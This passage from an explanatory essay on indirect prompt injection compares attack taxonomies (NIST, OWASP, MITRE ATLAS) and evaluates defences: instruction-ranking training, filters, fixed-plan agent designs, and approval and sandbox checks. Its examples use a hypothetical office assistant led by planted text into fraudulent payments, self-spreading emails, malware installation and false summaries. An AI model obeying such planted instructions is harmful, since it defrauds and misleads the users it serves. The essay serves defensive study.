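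It also describes the effect on the application but not on the people harmed. In the advertising case, it would cover the loss of integrity in a reviewer that obeyed, but not the money a shopper would lose. It also leaves out the customers who receive a self-spreading prompt from Ruth's address and the honest applicants whom a doctored résumé pushes down a list.

The 2025 edition's reference numbers show how much detail disappeared. Vassilev and colleagues gave separate numbers to planted text that leaks information from connected resources and planted text that persuades the user to reveal it. They also numbered availability attacks, with a separate number for those that make the model do needless, time-consuming work. But their section on integrity attacks through planted text has a single number, which the index calls "misaligned outputs". It covers a false summary, a link to a fake bank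 and a self-spreading email.

The revision could have moved abuse under integrity and still kept fraud, malware and manipulation as numbered types, much as it did for privacy. A defender could answer that the labels were poor, since the 2024 edition never defined fraud and the scam advertisement falls under two of them. Those flaws are a reason to define the labels better, and a firm reporting a false payment would still need a label for it.

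### How OWASP and MITRE sort attacks

Other widely used classifications sort attacks differently. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection, which is a technique. It also includes sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, which are results, and excessive agency, which means giving an application more permissions or freedom than it needs. The list has no entry for fraud. A false payment by Ruth's assistant would come under prompt injection and probably excessive agency.

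OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, is similarly mixed. Its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals, and a later one is the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The mixture does little harm in a list of priorities, because a developer can work through all ten entries without deciding which one an attack belongs to, but it makes the list less suitable for counting incidents.

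MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, separates technique from impact more clearly. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, such as gaining access or stealing data. Indirect prompt injection is one of the techniques. Impact is a separate tactic, and its entries include harms outside the system, divided into types such as financial, reputational and user harm.

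An analyst using ATLAS can therefore record a planted instruction and a financial loss separately, without having to classify the attack as either an integrity violation or abuse. ATLAS also covers attackers who have gained access or extra privileges but have not yet taken anything, so an analyst could also record the nine days at Binance.

### Would two labels per attack settle the matter?

A mixed case could get two labels, one for how the attacker redirected the application and one for who was harmed and how. If Ruth's assistant paid a false bill, the first label would be indirect prompt injection and the second would be financial loss to her firm. Whether abuse is a separate class would then matter much less, because the harm would be recorded either way.

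Using separate labels for harm and method also shows what information is missing. For Binance, an analyst could enter the theft of $6.3 billion as the harm and leave the method blank until someone establishes what the attackers did with the AI tool. With only one label per attack, the analyst would have to guess, and that guess could determine whether the largest theft of the year is later counted as an abuse violation.

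Some cases need more than one harm label. When Ruth's password is stolen, she loses private information immediately and may lose money later. The totals for each harm would then add up to more than the number of attacks, as the totals for objectives did in Khodayari and colleagues' count. Labels would also have to distinguish the harm an attacker intended from the harm that happened. Otherwise the scam advertisement would be labelled the same way as a successful fraud, even though its planted text is not known to have led any reviewer to approve it.

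The notice to scrapers would remain a problem because, although labels can describe how the text works and who loses access to the page, somebody must still decide whether the notice's writer was entitled to make the request.

Different people also often know the method and the harm. A platform may find planted text in an advertisement without learning who bought the glasses, while a shopper who complains to a bank cannot know that the seller also tried to deceive an AI reviewer. Unless the platform and the bank compare records, each can fill in only one of the two labels.

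## Which defences work against which category

A defence against planted instructions can act at any of four points. The company that makes the model can train it to rank instructions by their source. A filter can remove planted text before the model reads it. The developer can design the application so that outside text cannot trigger a sensitive action. A bank, a person or ordinary software can check an action before it takes effect. Even if Ruth's assistant had all four defences, they would protect her much better against a false payment than against bad advice.

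### Training models to rank instructions by source

OpenAI ranks the system prompt first, then the developer's message, the user's message and tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines what a model should do when these conflict. The model should start with every answer it could give and keep those that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. It should then apply each lower instruction in turn, ignoring any that would rule out all the remaining answers.

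Researchers trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow high-ranking messages over lower-ranking ones, even under attack. In each exercise, a high-ranking message set a simple task, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini disobey, then tested and revised it. A short program checked GPT-5-Mini's answer, and the training rewarded answers that followed the high-ranking message.

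A model can do well at such exercises by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden. Without these, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%.

The full training raised average resistance across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models by hand, with bounties for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The training modestly reduced everyday usefulness. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini's win rate fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

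The hand-made attacks targeted tasks like the secret PIN, so the 11.7% rate does not apply to email fraud. Read literally, the rule also allows any planted instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. A summary written in emojis would satisfy both Ruth's request and the instruction in the newsletter, so the developer has to add an instruction to ignore requests found in emails.

A ranking of instructions also doesn't determine which facts a model should believe. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models learn in training to treat tool results as a source of truth, because a web search is usually more reliable about the world than the user or the model's own memory. A model that refuses to follow instructions in an email may still believe the email's claims about a supplier's bank account.

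### Filtering out planted instructions

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to clean outside text before it reaches the main model. The filter receives the user's request along with the text and tries to delete only the commands unrelated to that request. It needs the request because outside text can contain commands the user wants to read, such as the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week".

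DataFilter cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% across three benchmarks, while usefulness fell by about 1%. It works with any model, including commercial ones with secret internals. Its developers did not test it against the strongest known attacks and expect those to get through.

Some other filters interfere more with the agent's ordinary work. *CT0* (2026) compared several on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A buyer who saw only the attack figures would think the two filters were similar.

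*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter on the user's input, a ranking of sources and a check on the answer. On three older models, this combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a filter checking each of Ruth's thirty emails would flag one or two harmless ones every Monday.

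Ahmed and colleagues cover misinformation attacks but count one as successful only if the answer triggers a content-moderation flag, so they would miss an answer that politely recommends the wrong timber merchant. DataFilter has a related weakness because its makers assume that every injection depends on a command. In the task-tampering benchmark, a filter likewise removed most overt commands but let most false facts through.

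### NIST's advice to expect some attacks to succeed

Vassilev and colleagues list training, detection and filtering as ways to reduce the risk of injection, but state in the 2025 edition that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". They say designers may therefore assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and suggest using several models with different permissions or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface.

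They also warn that new defences often look very powerful but soon prove fragile, and want researchers to try to break their own proposals before publishing them. Determined attackers have indeed defeated many published defences. NIST is still working on the subject. Its January 2026 request for information on securing AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks.

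### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from NIST's assumption. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that come close to this by giving up some flexibility. In one of the stricter designs, the model writes its plan as a short program before it reads any outside text.

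Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarise this week's emails about the Miller job and send the summary to Anna.

1. A planning model reads the system prompt and Ruth's request, and nothing else. It writes a program with three steps: find the emails, summarise them, send the result to Anna.
2. Ordinary software runs the search and stores the emails under a name, such as "messages". The planning model can refer to them by that name but never sees their contents.
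3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary. The software stores this as well.
4. The software sends the summary to the address in the plan.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the client list to a stranger, the second model may well follow it, but it has no way to send anything. The plan contains no step for forwarding and no address except Anna's. This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack, so clever wording doesn't weaken it.

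The planted text can still change the summary. Anna might receive a genuine email from Ruth's assistant with a false report that the customer has cancelled, or a false account number for the deposit. The summary could also contain a planted instruction to Anna's own assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their design fixes which actions the assistant takes and in what order, but leaves the contents of those actions open to tampering.

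Ruth's Monday question is an example of this gap. The plan would be to read the mail, summarise it and prepare a payment for each bill. Preparing payments is now a legitimate step, and the amounts and account numbers have to come from the emails. The design stops the assistant from doing anything outside this plan, but one of the payments it prepares may be fraudulent.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If Ruth tells the assistant to do whatever Anna asks in her last message, the steps are unknown until the message is read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that handles such requests by labelling all data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that combines the two counts as untrusted. The planning model may open a stored email, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks sensitive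 actions from that point on.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues built on FIDES at Microsoft in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Their agent, PRUDENTIA, has the rules in advance and plans around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole email as trustworthy. If Anna's message lists ten jobs, Ruth can approve the message once instead of ten separate actions.

The researchers tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use imitations of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Depending on the model and site, the attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no human approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, the tasks suited PRUDENTIA's design, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers have written there.

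The drawback was clearer on AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on outside text. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without asking anyone for approval, compared with 24% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every sensitive action. About four in ten of PRUDENTIA's tasks still needed a person or failed. Its security on AgentDojo also depends partly on the assumption that people would reject any malicious action they were asked to approve.

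*PlanGuard* (2026) also uses an isolated planner and reports that no attack succeeded on the InjecAgent benchmark. Those attacks aim at harmful actions or stolen data, so the result gives no evidence about whether the defence prevents false summaries.

### Checks outside the model

The fourth kind of defence limits what an agent can do instead of trying to prevent the model from misbehaving. A bank can refuse a payment above a limit, an approval screen can hold it until Ruth agrees, and a sandbox can confine a program to an isolated part of the computer. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the outcome ultimately depends on how much authority an agent still has after an attacker has redirected it.

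Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Many users of coding agents instead approve each command themselves, and the usual objection is that they soon approve by habit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) strongly supports that objection. Users of this coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one harmless request on screen. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

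A separate model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It uses extra computation and can block harmless work, though Anthropic does not report how often. Anthropic was promoting the product, and the testers were working on a practice project with little to lose. People guarding their own files would probably refuse more often, but the testers' rate of 13.6% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

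The same article reports that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded with the check switched on, in an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. This is weak evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models even with no extra safeguards.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people think more carefully about a few substantial questions than about hundreds of small ones. PRUDENTIA's endorsements follow the same principle. With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES and completed 73% of tasks, compared with 76% for FIDES.

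Ruth might approve a dozen payments a week, far fewer than the commands a developer approves in a day. These figures come from programming, not accounts departments, so we don't know whether she would also spot more of the bad ones.

The table sets the four defences against the three categories.

| Defence | Fraud | Malware | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fewer planted orders to pay or forward succeed | Fewer planted orders to install software succeed | Helps against open orders, but does not settle which facts to believe |
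| Filtering | Removes most open orders, but not a false bill | Removes most open orders | Misses many false facts |
| Fixed plan | Blocks payments outside the plan, but not false details within it | Blocks unplanned installations and forwarding | Does not correct the answer |
| Outside checks | Approval and limits can stop the payment | Isolation can contain the program | Have nothing to stop unless the answer leads to an action |

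### Stopping a fraudulent payment

A payment limit enforced by the bank applies regardless of what the assistant has read. Suppose the bank lets Ruth's assistant pay only suppliers already on file, up to $500 at a time, and holds any other payment until she confirms it. If planted text causes the assistant to try to send $2,000 to a new account, the bank will hold the payment.

The list of approved suppliers matters more than the spending limit. A $3 licence fee like the one Zscaler found would fall under almost any limit, but the scammer would not be on the list. However, a strict list stops the assistant from buying from a new shop without asking, which is a nuisance for an office manager and makes a shopping agent nearly useless.

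Deciding which other actions need approval is harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating an email to a colleague as safe merely because it stays inside the company. The fake invoices of October 2026 contained a request for such an email, so a rule exempting internal mail from approval would have let the assistant forward them to the accounts department.

Approval also depends on what the approver can see. If the assistant writes the note explaining a payment, an attacker who controls the assistant can also control what the note says. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that approval screens show where each piece of data came from. For Ruth, the most useful screen would show the account number on the invoice beside the one the firm paid last time, with ordinary software comparing the two.

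None of this helps if the assistant deceives Ruth into making the payment herself, because her bank then receives a normal instruction from its customer. To check the request, she would have to phone the merchant on a number she already had.

### Containing malware

Isolation works even when the model has been fooled. Forever Security relied on this when it tested Codex in a virtual machine, where the malicious package could not reach the researchers' own files.

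Removing permissions has a similar effect. An agent that sorts bug reports, as Cline's did, needs to read them and attach labels. If it cannot run commands, an attacker who plants an instruction in a report has no obvious way to get the credentials for publishing software.

A sandbox can keep a coding agent from damaging systems outside it, but it doesn't make the agent's code safe to use elsewhere. If a hijacked agent adds a harmful component to a program, the developer may unknowingly include it in the finished product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the agent read only trusted documentation and code while it performs sensitive actions, but they admit that this makes the agent significantly less useful.

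A fixed plan could slow down a message that copies itself. The assistant can't forward the message to everyone in Ruth's address book, because she never asked for that, but a reply she did ask for could still contain a copy. At the infection rate of about one in five measured for Morris II, an outbreak dies out if each infected assistant writes to fewer than five new people before someone cleans it up, but an assistant in a busy sales office could write to more than that in a morning.

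These defences do little about a harmful link in an otherwise ordinary answer, because the assistant has only written text and the infection begins when the user clicks. The browser and the operating system then have to protect the user.

### Correcting a manipulated answer

Approval and isolation cannot correct a false summary, because the assistant does nothing forbidden when it reads the mail and reports on it, as Ruth asked. A defence has to examine the summary itself.

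One approach is to show sources. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a product recommender that quotes a customer review for each advantage and drawback it lists. If Ruth's assistant recommends a timber merchant because of free delivery, it could show the line in the merchant's price quotation that promises this. Ruth can then quickly check the assistant's claim, but she can't see whether the assistant left out a rival's offer of free delivery. The researchers make the same point about products that a recommender unfairly passes over. They also expect some users to ignore the quoted reviews once checking becomes tedious.

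A stronger design processes each source in isolation. A separate copy of the model reads each quotation and fills in a fixed form with details such as the price, delivery date and deposit. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. An instruction in one quotation to disparage the other two has no effect, because the copy that reads it has no access to them and the form has no field for opinions. The merchant can still make the model misreport its own price, but it could have done that by writing a false price in the quotation, and Ruth would find out when the bill came.

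This works best when someone can list in advance what matters. A form with fixed fields would leave out, for example, that a merchant once drove out on a Saturday to replace a warped board. For résumés, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose fields such as years of experience, which an employer can verify. They argue from the logic of these designs and report no attack tests, so there is no success rate to compare with the figures for payments or commands.

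Comparing sources also requires them to be independent. The models in Zscaler's test never accepted the fake DeBank site when they could compare it with the real one. If the attacker had written most of the pages, reading more of them would not have helped. When Ruth asks whether a contract contains a cancellation fee, there is nothing to compare it with, because the contract is the only source.

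For a single document, she needs an independent check. Having a second assistant read the same file is a weak check, because it reads the same planted text and may run on the same model. A check against something the attacker can't edit is better. In the refund case from the task-tampering benchmark, a few lines of ordinary software could have blocked any refund larger than the order record allowed.

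That case suggests that manipulation is not always the hardest category to defend against. When a manipulated judgement leads to a payment or a change of access, and a reliable record exists, software can check the judgement against that record, as it would check a fraudulent payment. But fraud is as hard to stop as manipulation when the assistant deceives a person into paying.

The view is right about open-ended advice, because no record shows which merchant is best for the firm. Ruth could still read all three quotations herself before placing a large order and accept the assistant's choice for a small one, where second-best oak would cost her little.
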